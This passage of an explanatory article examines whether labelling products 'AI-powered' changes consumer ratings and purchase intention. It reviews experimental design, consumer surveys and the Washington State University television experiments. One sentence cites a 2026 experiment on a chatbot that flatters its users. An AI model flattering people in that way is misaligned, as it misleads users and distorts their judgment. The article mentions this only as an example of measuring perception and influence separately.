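# Does calling a feature "AI-powered" change how people rate it?

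## What a labelling effect is and how experiments measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things like recognise images, make forecasts or write text. Manufacturers print the term on televisions, vacuum cleaners and computer mice, and online shops put it above automatic summaries of customer reviews. Some laws require it on machine-made content. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made pictures, gives the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act as an example, and notes that the usual justification for such rules is preventing deception. Since about 2019, researchers in marketing, psychology and human-computer interaction have run experiments on whether the term itself changes what people expect of a thing, how they rate it, and whether they buy or use it. The same question applies to related terms such as "smart", "algorithm" and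 "Autopilot" (Tesla's name for its driver-assistance system).

A labelling effect is a difference in how people respond to a thing because of what it is called, when the thing itself stays the same. Suppose some shoppers read a page that says a television has an "AI-powered" picture, others read the same page without those words, and the first group rates the television lower. The television is identical, so the gap is a labelling effect. A technology effect is a difference that comes from what the thing is or does, when the label stays the same. When someone in a shop compares a television advertised as AI-powered with an ordinary one, both the label and the technology differ, so the two effects are mixed.

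Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a questionnaire. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, income, interest in gadgets and everything else, apart from random noise. Any further difference in their answers is an effect of the version they read, as EGAP's guide for social scientists, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, explains. In the simplest labelling experiment, the versions differ by a single term. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, wrote questionnaire items with a gap in them ("… is complex") and filled the gap with a different term for each group. They excluded anyone who could not afterwards recall which term they had read, because a label can't be tested fairly on people who didn't notice it.

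Langer and colleagues point out that in many labelling studies, the term was nearly all that participants learned about the system. They read that "an algorithm" or "a computer" would make a decision, but not how it worked or how well. With so little other information, people have to rely on the word. The same word may well have less effect on how they rate a product they can see and handle.

### AI compared with what?

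Experiments measure a labelling effect against a comparison condition, which is what the group that does not see the AI label sees instead. Three comparison conditions are common, and they test different things.

A researcher can compare "AI" with an unlabelled condition, in which participants read nothing about the technology or the source. This is close to a seller's decision about whether to add the word. But adding "AI" also implies that the product is advanced, and perhaps any such claim would change the ratings. If the comparison group instead reads another technical term, such as "high tech", both groups are told that the product is sophisticated, so the difference in ratings is closer to the effect of "AI" in particular. The two comparisons can give opposite results. If people rate "AI" above no label but below "high tech", the effect of "AI" is positive in the first comparison and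 negative in the second.

The remaining choice is to compare AI with a person, for example by attributing the same medical advice to a chatbot or to a doctor. If the ratings differ, people may have marked the advice down because a machine gave it, or up because a doctor did. An unlabelled group helps to tell which happened, which is one reason to run all three conditions together. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* used all three with political messages, on the reasoning that the unlabelled version resembles ordinary online content with no stated author, while the human label allows a direct comparison between two named sources.

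People who see no label still guess whether AI was involved. When Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, used unlabelled pictures as a control, they presumed that most participants would think a human had made them. A pre-test supported this, but they listed the lack of a direct check as a limitation. If half the unlabelled group had assumed that a machine made the pictures, the comparison would have understated the effect of that belief.

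### Expecting, intending, rating and doing

"People reacted badly to the AI label" can mean at least four things, depending on what the researchers recorded.

Expectancy is how well people think they or a system will perform before they try it. Stated intention is what people say they would do. Consumer research usually measures purchase intention, a rating of how likely people are to buy. Ratings after use come from people who have tried the feature, for example by reading a summary, following a forecast or moving a mouse, so they can reflect that experience as well as the label. A behavioural outcome is something people actually do, such as buying, signing up or following advice.

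A label can shift one of these without changing the others. Someone may expect less of an AI forecast, but rate it highly after using it for a week and finding it accurate. Someone else may report a low intention to buy an AI television, then buy it because it is the cheapest in the shop. Morwitz, in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, reviewed 60 years of research and concluded that stated intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. A drop in purchase intention is therefore a reason to suspect lost sales, but it doesn't show how many were lost. Similarly, people's opinion of a system may not show how much it influences them. For this reason, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that flatters its users, measured the two separately.

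### Separating the technology from the label

An experiment that varies only the label can measure only a labelling effect. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on pictures of faces for this kind of limitation. Some researchers had changed the picture and left viewers to guess its origin, while others had used only real photographs and changed the stated origin. Neither group could compare the effect of the picture with the effect of the label. The second group also could not test wrong labels in both directions, because they had no AI-generated faces to label as real.

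The remedy is to vary both independently. With two technologies and two labels this gives four groups, hence the name two-by-two design. Write Y(T, L) for the average rating that people give to technology T under label L. Then:

- the labelling effect for technology T is Y(T, "AI") − Y(T, no label);
- the technology effect under label L is Y(AI, L) − Y(conventional, L).

Take two weather apps. One computes its forecasts with an AI model, the other with a conventional physical simulation, and people rate the app they were given from 1 to 7 after using it for a month. These ratings are invented:

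| | No label | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Conventional forecast | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Across the rows, the label lowers the rating of the AI forecast by 0.6 points (5.0 − 5.6) and that of the conventional one by 0.4 (4.6 − 5.0), an average labelling effect of −0.5. Down the columns, the AI forecast scores 0.6 points higher than the conventional one without the label and 0.4 higher with it, an average technology effect of +0.5. Suppose a journalist compares only the two versions on the market, an AI forecast advertised as AI and a conventional forecast with no label. Both score 5.0 because people's preference for the AI forecasts and their dislike of the label cancel out, so the journalist would wrongly conclude that AI makes no difference to users.

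The labelling effect also differs between the rows by 0.2 points, a difference statisticians call an interaction. In a real study, it might mean that the label lowers the rating of the better product more, or it might be noise.

In the bottom right cell, a conventional forecast is falsely labelled as AI. When a company describes a product as using AI when it doesn't, or as using more AI than it does, the practice is called AI washing. Researchers use false labels in the laboratory to test for a placebo effect of AI, which is a change in experience or performance that comes from believing that AI is helping when it is not. They compare this cell with the one to its left, where the same conventional forecast has no label.

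Experiments that vary both the actual source and the label are less common than those that vary the label alone, because they need two real technologies as well as two descriptions. Mitrevska and colleagues crossed AI-made and real faces with three labels (none, "Made with AI" and "Made by a human"). *AI can help people feel heard* varied the actual and presumed sources of supportive messages separately, and another team showed real and AI-made news images with and without a source label. Machine-written text may read differently from a person's whatever its label, so some of what looks like a reaction to AI may be a reaction to the prose. For this reason, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) looked at the displayed source together with the style of the advice.

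### Three readings of a negative effect

Even if the labelling effect is negative and robust, it has at least three possible explanations, and the two-by-two design does not distinguish between them.

People may dislike the technology itself. They believe that the product uses AI and they mind, even if they think it works as well, costs as much and is as safe as the alternative. (This is an attitude, and it is compatible with a positive technology effect, as with the users in the invented example who got better forecasts from AI and rated them lower on learning where they came from.)

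Or people may infer something else from the label. "AI" might suggest a microphone that collects data on a television, little effort by the author on an essay, or a risk of strange errors on a medical device. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), reviewing research on AI labels, mentions the assumption that an AI-labelled headline was fully automated, with no journalist involved. Mitrevska and colleagues write that a source label "supplies a category" but gives no evidence about the thing it is attached to. People then fill in the rest from what they believe about the category.

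People may instead dislike the term "AI" because it sounds like marketing. A shopper who has seen it on toothbrushes may assume that the seller has nothing better to advertise. The shopper could react this way without objecting to AI itself or even believing that the product uses it.

The inference reading is the hardest to rule out, for a reason that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain for political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. In their running example, some survey respondents read that a foreign country is "a democracy" and others read that it is not. The researchers want to measure the effect of democracy alone. But democracies are more often in Europe, so respondents who read that the country is a democracy will reasonably also think it more likely to be European, and the two groups will differ in both beliefs. Preventing this requires what Dafoe and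 colleagues call information equivalence, which means that all versions of a survey leave respondents with the same beliefs about the background features. Random assignment does not ensure this, because the beliefs diverge after assignment, when people read the text.

How much this matters depends on the question being asked. A manufacturer deciding whether to print "AI" on the box wants to know the word's total effect, including the inferences buyers draw from it. Dafoe and colleagues make the same allowance for studies of whether "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" wins more support, because those studies are about the wording itself. Someone who wants to know whether the public objects to AI has to separate that objection from the inferences, and two methods that Dafoe and colleagues discuss apply here. Researchers can ask about the unstated features ("Does this television record what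 you say?") and compare the groups' answers. They can also fix those features in the text, by telling both groups that the television has no microphone. If the labelling effect then shrinks, inferences about those features probably caused part of it. If it stays, it may still come from some inference that nobody thought to rule out.

To test whether people are reacting to "AI-powered" as marketing language, researchers can make the same claim in different words, such as "machine learning" or a plain account of what the feature does. These comparisons are imperfect because people draw different inferences from a new term, and a plain account may leave them unaware that AI is involved.

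### Sizes, intervals and designs

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If individual ratings of the weather apps had a standard deviation of 1.25, the half-point labelling effect would be a d of 0.4, ignoring the minus sign. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and prefers comparison with other effects in the same field. Lakens also recommends a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random person from the group with the higher average scores higher than a random person from the other group. This chance is 50% when there is no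 effect and about 61% for a d of 0.4, assuming bell-shaped scores. So even with this labelling effect, the person who saw the label would give the higher rating in about 39% of random pairs.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) that if researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An estimate of −0.4 points with an interval from −0.7 to −0.1 suggests a negative effect of uncertain size. The same estimate with an interval from −1.0 to 0.2 is compatible with a large penalty, no effect, or a slight benefit. Researchers would call the second result "not statistically significant", but it doesn't show that the label has no effect. To support a claim of no effect, Schubert and colleagues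 recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, perhaps a d of 0.2, and check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

Researchers can show each participant one condition and compare groups (a between-subjects design), or show each participant both conditions and compare that person's own responses (a within-subjects design). Within-subjects designs detect smaller effects with fewer people, but List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, names three extra assumptions they require: everybody stays to the end, responses do not drift over time, and the effect of one condition does not linger into the next. The last assumption is the doubtful one for labels, because a person who has just rated a painting labelled "by a human" will compare it with the next one labelled "by AI", and can probably guess what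 the study is about. This can produce demand effects, in which participants guess the hypothesis and answer so as to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, argue that online survey experiments are fairly robust to demand effects.

Careful within-subjects studies at least rule out the items themselves as the explanation for the result. In *Where does the bias begin?*, every painting carried the human label for half of the participants and the AI label for the other half. Horton and colleagues used both designs for their pictures and considered the between-subjects version more conservative. In everyday shopping, a shelf with an "AI" television next to a plain one resembles a within-subjects design, and a web page for a single product resembles a between-subjects one.

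The study design also affects d. Within-subjects studies often divide by the spread of people's rating changes between conditions, which is smaller than the spread of ratings between people when the two ratings are closely related. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the same half-point effect that gave a d of 0.4 between subjects gives a d of 0.63.

### Why a mediator does not prove the path

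Many labelling studies also claim to explain the effect, usually through mediation analysis, a statistical method used to argue that a label changes an outcome by first changing something else, such as trust. A common candidate is emotional trust, which means feeling secure and comfortable relying on something, as distinct from judging it competent. Researchers measure emotional trust and purchase intention in the same questionnaire. They estimate how much the label lowers purchase intention, then estimate it again while holding trust statistically constant. If the effect shrinks, they attribute the reduction to trust.

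This analysis is weak because the experiment randomly assigns the label but not people's level of trust. People who enjoy gadgets probably trust an AI television more and are also keener to buy one for other reasons, but the analysis attributes all of that keenness to trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the label lowers trust by 1 point and purchase intention by 0.5, and that each point of trust actually adds 0.2 to purchase intention. Trust then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5-point drop. But if gadget lovers inflate the estimated effect of a point of trust to 0.5, the analysis will attribute the whole drop to trust.

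Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, uses an example about students and quizzes to explain why random assignment gives no protection here. The same argument applies to shoppers. If the label lowers trust, and two shoppers report equal trust although only one saw the label, the one who saw it must have been more trusting to begin with, and was very likely the keener buyer. Holding trust constant therefore compares different kinds of people, which undoes the randomisation. Simonsohn thinks this problem alone affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses.

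Not wanting a product may also lower the trust people report in it, because they may use low trust to justify their decision. *Beauty Is Human* similarly warns that when people both rate an artwork and judge who made it, the answers will be linked, and researchers cannot tell which belief drives the other unless they manipulate one of them. For trust, this would require an experiment that raised or lowered it directly, which is hard to do without also changing other beliefs about the product. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) argues that even experiments cannot remove some of the threats to claims about mediators.

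Because participants are randomly assigned to see the label or not, an experiment can show whether the label changes a mediator such as trust. If people who saw "AI" report less trust than people who did not, the label lowered the trust they reported. Showing that this loss of trust stopped them from buying requires separate evidence.

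## Consumer surveys about AI in brand messages

Surveys of what people think of AI in marketing are quicker to run than experiments, and companies that sell to marketing departments often pay for them. *Future of the Web 2026* (2026), a report by WordPress VIP, which runs websites for large organisations, reports that 60% of consumers "say AI in a brand's messaging is a turnoff, not a feature". Several trade publications repeated this figure in 2026. Talker Research, a polling company, surveyed 1,200 American adults with internet access online between 15 and 20 April 2026. It also surveyed 800 marketing executives and website specialists, but the 60% refers only to the consumers.

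### The 60% figure

*Consumers Lack Trust in AI Search Results* (Demand Gen Report, 2026) reports that 60% of consumers say it is a turn-off "when a business uses AI in its messaging". This is the fullest paraphrase of the finding. WordPress VIP prints the figure without the question or the answer options, and Talker Research omits it from its own summary, which links to a separate questionnaire.

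"Using AI in messaging" can mean having a chatbot write advertisements or advertising that a product contains AI. CXM's *Consumers Have Yet to Find a Brand that Uses AI in Messaging* assumes the second meaning and interprets the survey result as a judgment of AI language in taglines and product pages. But much of the rest of the survey was about machine-made content and automated helpers. For example, Talker Research asked how long it takes people to tire of bot-made content and whether they find humans or AI more helpful on a company's website. Respondents with those topics in mind may well have been objecting to machine-written text.

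The answer options matter too. If people could only choose between "turn-off" and "feature", those who didn't care had to choose one anyway. When related questions included a middle option, 32% of respondents chose it in the Gallup survey described below, and 41% did in the YouGov survey.

Journalists then changed the result when they reported it. CXM wrote that "half" of consumers called AI in messaging a turn-off, which is too low to be a rounding of 60%. Sampling error would not explain the difference either, since the 95% confidence interval for a random sample of 1,200 runs from about 57% to 63%. Tom's Guide's *Companies are adding AI to their marketing* made the result sound stronger, calling AI a "major" turn-off and adding that people were "immediately" put off. Demand Gen Report says 86% of consumers always or sometimes look for the original source after reading an AI summary, while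 Talker Research's own summary describes 86% as "distrustful of AI results". If both figures come from the same answers, Talker Research counted people who only sometimes check a source as distrusting AI.

WordPress VIP has a commercial interest in the survey's results. It argues that companies earn trust through their own websites, and it sells a platform for those websites. The chapter with the 60% figure also promotes a webinar and lists one of the company's own products, Parse.ly, among the tools a business might use. Its parent company, Automattic, pitches the survey to marketing agencies in *Nobody has Won AI Brand Visibility Yet. That's the Opening for Agencies*. The 60% may still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose which questions to fund and which answers to feature, and a finding that most consumers don't mind would have been less useful for its marketing.

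### Features, advertisements and the word

Surveys about AI and brands ask about at least three different things, and people can reasonably give a different answer to each.

Some pollsters ask about AI as a product feature. The market research company Circana found that about 35% of US consumers do not want AI in their devices, according to Tom's Guide's *'I simply do not need it'*. Their main reason was that they didn't need it, many also mentioned privacy or cost, and few said that AI was too complicated. YouGov asked people in 17 markets how a company's use of AI in its products or services would affect their decision to buy. *How AI affects consumer buying decisions* (Shah, 2024) reports that an average of 21% said they would be more likely to buy, 21% said less likely, and 41% said it would make no difference. In India, 52% said more likely. In a later YouGov survey in the US, 71% of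 adults would not pay extra for AI assistant features, though some of them might still like to have the features for free, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*.

Other pollsters ask about advertisements that companies make with AI. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, found that 49% of Americans view the practice negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally. Acceptance depended heavily on what the AI did. If the business disclosed its use of AI, 75% accepted employees using it to brainstorm or write early drafts. Fewer, 53%, accepted AI-made text, images or video in the finished advertisement, and 62% rejected AI-made people or voices even with disclosure. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found in October 2025 that half of 1,539 US consumers would prefer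 brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and content for consumers.

The best-known figures in The Harris Poll's *I Never Asked for This* (2026) also concern AI in advertisements. Harris presented it at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026 with the 4As, a trade association of American advertising agencies, and Infillion, an advertising technology company. Marketing Brew (2026) quotes several of the items. In the study, 78% of consumers said AI makes ads "feel less authentic". Suspecting that AI had made an ad would lower the trust of 73% in it, and 63% would be less inclined to buy from a brand with AI-generated ads. In Britain, The Harris Poll UK's *The Authenticity Trade-Off* similarly found that 66% think AI-generated ads feel less authentic and 64% think they suggest less effort. Yet 79% wanted brands to always disclose their use of AI.

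Harris also came closer to asking about the word itself in the Cannes study, where 65% agreed that they would be delighted never to hear "meaningless AI marketing" from brands again. This item is loaded because someone who enjoys reading about useful AI features could also want meaningless marketing to end. The finding that 78% find brands "cringey" when they over-use AI has the same problem, since over-using something already means using it too much.

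Young adults seem to be the age group most hostile to AI in advertisements but also the keenest on AI in devices, so it's a mistake to merge the two questions. In Gallup's survey, 66% of people aged 18 to 29 viewed AI-made advertising negatively, the highest share of any age group. In Circana's, 82% of people aged 18 to 24 were interested in at least one device with AI, and interest fell steadily with age. The comparison is rough because the age bands differ and Circana's figure includes people interested in only one device. Even so, a phone maker that read only Gallup's results might hide an AI feature that its youngest customers want.

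Harris treated the questions as one in its advice to brands. In an article about the festival, The Harris Poll (2026) warned that "Saying 'AI' can cost you the sale" and cited the 78% and 63% figures as support, but those figures are about AI in advertisements and brands that use AI-generated advertisements. A local news site ran the headline *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026), although none of the figures in its article is about labels.

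### Why a direct question cannot measure a labelling effect

The main problem with these surveys is that they have no comparison group, which better wording would not fix. In an experiment, each group rates one version and the researcher calculates the difference. A survey respondent has to imagine a brand that mentions AI, imagine the same brand without it, and report the difference.

The answers also don't measure the size of that difference. Someone whose chance of buying would fall from 50% to 49% can truthfully answer "less likely", and so can someone who would never buy from the brand again. Harris's 63% could therefore correspond to a large loss of sales or a negligible one. In YouGov's survey, equal shares of people said "more likely" and "less likely", but the average effect would be zero only if the two groups' reactions were equally strong.

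Survey questions about AI also direct attention to it and give respondents little else to consider. Someone choosing a television is thinking about the price, the screen size and whether it will fit on the wall, and may never notice "AI-powered" on the box. The Harris study's subtitle about "Uninvited AI" suggests how its sponsors saw the subject, though the respondents may never have seen it.

People are also not very good at predicting their own reactions. Morwitz's review found that even stated intentions to buy a product predict sales only imperfectly, and "would you trust an ad less if you suspected AI?" is a more hypothetical question. People presumably answer it by remembering AI-made ads they have noticed, which are likely to be the clumsy ones. In Gallup's survey, 79% said they had seen an ad in the past 30 days that looked AI-made, but they could not report AI-made ads they didn't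 recognize.

General attitudes to AI are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that more American adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. Yet about half of adults use chatbots, substantially more than in 2024, and about a third have a smart speaker. People can use a technology that worries them, and some users may not be worried. Still, the rise in chatbot use would have been hard to predict from people's worries.

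A pollster could fix much of this cheaply by running the survey as an experiment in which a random half of respondents see the brand's message with the word "AI" and the rest see it without. The survey would still measure what people say about the brand rather than what they buy.

### Tracking attitudes over time

Surveys are more useful for following changes in opinion. If a question is slightly slanted, it is probably slanted in much the same way every year, so the changes can be informative even when the level isn't. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

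| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The two-point rise in the last year could be noise, since the 2026 survey alone, with 3,488 respondents, has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew's 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. But the new wording gave nearly the same result a year later, so the change probably made little difference. Researchers who ran labelling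 experiments before 2023 were therefore testing the word "AI" on a less worried public.

Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's results barely changed between 2025 and 2026. Both may be right, since people can change their minds about AI's effects on society without feeling differently about it in their own lives.

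Survey results can't be compared over time if the question or the sample changes too much. EMARKETER wrote that resistance to paying for AI was growing, based on two surveys that asked about different products. It compared the 71% of US adults who would not pay extra for AI assistant features with the 45% in an earlier YouGov survey who would not pay extra for AI features on smartphones, so the gap may reflect the product rather than the date. International trends have a similar weakness. Ipsos found that 52% of adults across 30 countries were nervous about AI products in 2025, up two points in a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the set of countries in this annual survey has changed over time.

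Surveys can also help experimenters decide what to test and what to hold constant. Circana's respondents mentioned privacy and cost, so an experiment could keep both the same in every product description. More than two-thirds of consumers in the Harris study regarded AI as largely a "marketing ploy", which fits the idea that people react to the term as sales talk.

### What companies have done about the word

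Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps and advertising, reported double-digit growth in advertising with AI-related terms in several industries, including health and financial services, according to Marketing Brew. "AI-powered" was especially popular in app descriptions.

The best-known brands in Marketing Brew's article took positions on using AI to make ads, not on labelling products as "AI". A company could make its ads by hand and still use that label on its products. Coca-Cola used AI to generate holiday ads, and the vodka brand Svedka used it to produce and animate the robots in a Super Bowl ad. Apple has released behind-the-scenes footage to emphasise that its ads are handcrafted.

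Roche (2026), in *WordPress VIP Argues That Saying "AI" Could Be Costing You Customers*, reports a story from Brian Alvey, the chief technology officer of WordPress VIP. Alvey knew people whose product had a lot of AI in its two most expensive packages, which sold poorly. When the sellers deleted the word "AI" from the pricing page but kept the features, sales of those packages rose. Roche presents this single story as a general finding about products with AI in their marketing.

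Alvey's anecdote is in one way more relevant than any of the surveys, because it compares sales of the same product before and after the word changed. But Alvey didn't name the company or give any figures, and works for the sponsor of the 60% survey. Sales could also have risen because of the season, a discount or other edits to the page. To rule these out, the sellers would have had to randomly assign visitors to the two versions of the page during the same weeks. Since 2019, researchers have randomly assigned people to different descriptions of products such as televisions and vacuum cleaners, though they have mostly measured purchase intention, not sales.

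## Televisions and vacuum cleaners described with and without the words "artificial intelligence"

Most headlines about AI labels putting shoppers off trace to one paper, which Mesut Cicek and Dogan Gursoy of Washington State University and Lu Lu of Temple University published in June 2024. In six experiments, Americans read descriptions of products and services, and those who read that a product used AI said they were less likely to buy it. More than 1,000 adults took part, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. Cicek said the results were "all the same" in eight categories of product and service.

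The paper made the news in the summer of 2024 and again in June 2025, when the Wall Street Journal covered it. Landymore's *Something Hilarious Happens When Potential Customers See That a Product Has AI* followed the Journal's coverage and described the paper as published that month. Readers could easily have mistaken the second round of headlines for a second study that confirmed the first.

### The six experiments

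According to Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?*, the first experiment had one group read about an "AI-powered" high-tech television while the other read "new technology" instead, and the AI group said they were less likely to buy it. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu then found the same pattern with other products and services, including a car and customer service, and tested whether emotional trust could explain it.

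Further experiments compared products that people consider risky to buy with products they don't. The risky group included self-driving cars, investment services and medical diagnosis, as Tulfo reports in *Brands should avoid this popular term. It's turning off customers*. TechSpot names vacuum cleaners and service delivery robots as low-risk products. Sean Captain's Wall Street Journal article, which JL (2025) reposted in *New Research*, adds televisions, refrigerators and customer service. The three articles name eight items in total, the same number as the university's categories.

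Captain writes that each experiment had two groups of around 100 people, so the six experiments would have had about 1,200 people in total. This probably explains why Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, gives the sample as about 200 while the university gives more than 1,000.

The university's announcement and the news reports don't include the average ratings, standard deviations or effect sizes (Cohen's d) for any of the six experiments, or the full text that participants read. Gursoy told Tulfo that purchase intention was "significantly lower" in every case. If Gursoy meant statistically significant at the usual 5% level, then with 100 people in each group, each observed drop was at least about 0.28 standard deviations.

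Six significant results out of six would also be surprising if the true effect were small. With a true d of 0.2, an experiment of this size reaches significance about 29% of the time, and all six would do so less than once in a thousand attempts. With a true d of 0.5, all six would reach significance about 70% of the time. So the label's true effect in these experiments was probably closer to medium than to small, unless the six were selected for their favourable results from a larger number of attempts.

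### What the other group read

Accounts differ on what the "artificial intelligence" descriptions were compared with. The university says that the two television descriptions were identical except that one omitted the term "artificial intelligence", which sounds as if no other label replaced it. Gursoy told Rogelberg that the comparison term was "high tech", and Tulfo describes it in the same way. Captain quotes two other phrases, "new technology" and "equipped with cutting-edge technologies".

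The more specific accounts are probably right. Electronic Specifier and Captain both give "new technology", and Electronic Specifier connects it to the television. "High tech" would then be Gursoy's shorthand for the comparison phrases. The university correctly says that the second description omitted "artificial intelligence", but doesn't say what replaced it. Captain doesn't say which products were "equipped with cutting-edge technologies", so the exact comparison is unclear for most of the eight items.

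If the second group read "new technology", the experiment shows that "AI-powered" sells a television less well than another flattering phrase does, but not that shoppers prefer a television with no such phrase. A manufacturer who simply deletes "AI-powered" might even lose sales. Only a comparison with an unlabelled television, which the university seems to describe, would test the effect of deleting it. "Cutting-edge" also praises the product outright, while "AI-powered" only names a technology, so the praise may account for some of the gap.

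Cicek advised companies to describe features or benefits and "avoid the AI buzzwords". That may be good advice, but the experiments compared "artificial intelligence" with "new technology", which is also a buzzword and describes no feature. Electronic Specifier's suggestion that marketers write "cutting-edge technology" or "advanced technology" is closer to what the experiments tested.

The university also calls the television "smart". If both groups understood that it was a smart television, they already had reason to think it connected to the internet and collected data on them. In that case, the experiment measured the effect of adding "AI" to the description of a product that people already consider computerised. The effect for a plain toaster could be larger or smaller.

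### The emotional trust account

Cicek, Gursoy and Lu attribute the drop in purchase intention to the AI label lowering emotional trust. Gursoy told Tulfo that most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on their feelings about it. The researchers distinguish emotional trust from cognitive trust, the judgment that a system is competent. In their account, people expect a machine to be free of human error, so they quickly lose cognitive trust when it makes a mistake.

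The second step is open to Simonsohn's objection to mediation analysis because the researchers measured trust rather than assigned it. Emotional trust is probably correlated with other beliefs that the label changes, such as how much data the product collects or how often it will break. An analysis that includes only trust will attribute the effects of those beliefs to trust.

Gursoy seems to think it is still unclear why people dislike AI. In Captain's article, Gursoy says the team is working on further projects to find out, and the researchers speculate that privacy is one reason. Gursoy gave Rogelberg a different reason, that AI threatens human identity because "Nothing's supposed to be more intelligent than us."

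An experiment that raises trust directly would be a better test. *Beyond Black Boxes* comes closer, with three studies of a label certifying that an AI system is trustworthy. The label raised both cognitive and affective (emotional) trust and made people more willing to use the system. In the mediation analysis, however, cognitive trust accounted for the increase in willingness. This doesn't refute the emotional account, since a certificate is mainly a claim about quality and might be expected to work through judgments of quality. The researchers also measured both kinds of trust rather than assigning them. Still, the result suggests that sellers could win back some buyers with evidence that the product works.

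In *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) think that people resist AI products partly because the products seem to lack human qualities. They propose adding a sentence about the human data behind the system, for example that an AI developing ready-made meals learned from "millions of people's food and taste preferences". They predicted that this would raise purchase intention by making people feel that some human essence had passed into the product, and the first of their four experiments supported the prediction. If the effect is real, a seller can reduce resistance by adding this explanation while keeping the word "AI".

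### Product risk and human contact

The label had a larger negative effect on high-risk products, which the university describes as products people feel uncertain or anxious about buying because failure could cost them money or injure them. According to Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, "AI" lowers emotional trust further when more can go wrong. Tulfo adds that most participants in both risk groups would not buy, but this is weak evidence about the label, because most people asked about any particular vacuum cleaner presumably have no plans to buy it.

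A competing explanation is that the word "AI" changes what people imagine more for some products than for others. People may picture much the same vacuum cleaner with or without the word, but they may picture an AI-powered car as one that drives itself and a car with "new technology" as one with a better engine. They may also assume that an AI diagnosis tool replaces the doctor. This is a failure of information equivalence in Dafoe and colleagues' sense. People who turned down the AI car may have been rejecting a self-driving car, and they might have rejected one even if the advertisement had never used the word "AI".

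Cars also differ from vacuum cleaners in price, familiarity and other ways besides risk. Researchers could isolate the effect of risk by keeping the product the same and varying only how risky the AI's task is, for instance by comparing a car in which AI chooses the music with one in which AI applies the brakes.

The refrigerator doesn't fit the risk explanation well, because people were less enthusiastic about an AI refrigerator than about any other product in the low-risk group. In Captain's article, Gursoy attributes this to consumers seeing few benefits in a refrigerator that costs more, needs software updates and may track what they eat. Televisions may have a similar problem, since only 28% of respondents to a survey for gfu's *AI meets hardware* saw a benefit of AI in televisions.

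Gursoy's later work on hotels and restaurants, with Yingwei Xu, Gongmei Zhou and Ruiying Cai, also suggests that something other than risk is involved. Hollenbeck reports in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* that telling customers about AI lowered their trust in services that depend on luxury and personal connection, such as dining recommendations, but had little effect on functional services such as check-in. Risk would not predict this difference, since a bad restaurant recommendation is no more dangerous than a failed check-in. The researchers attribute the discomfort mainly to fears that AI will surpass human intelligence and to the feeling that it challenges human uniqueness. Hollenbeck gives no ratings or effect sizes, and reports on trust rather than purchase intention. Still, the check-in result suggests that mentioning AI is not a disadvantage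 everywhere.

Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, found a similar division in online shopping. They labelled the model in a product picture as either AI-generated or human. The AI label made the picture seem eerier, which raised the perceived risk of the product and made people less inclined to express themselves through it. The effect was stronger for symbolic products and disappeared for functional ones. The label described the picture rather than the product, but in both this experiment and the hospitality study, people minded AI less when they only wanted something to work.

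### Experiments in which AI did no harm

The other recent product experiments used a different product, wording or comparison condition from the television experiment, so none is an exact replication. Some found the opposite result.

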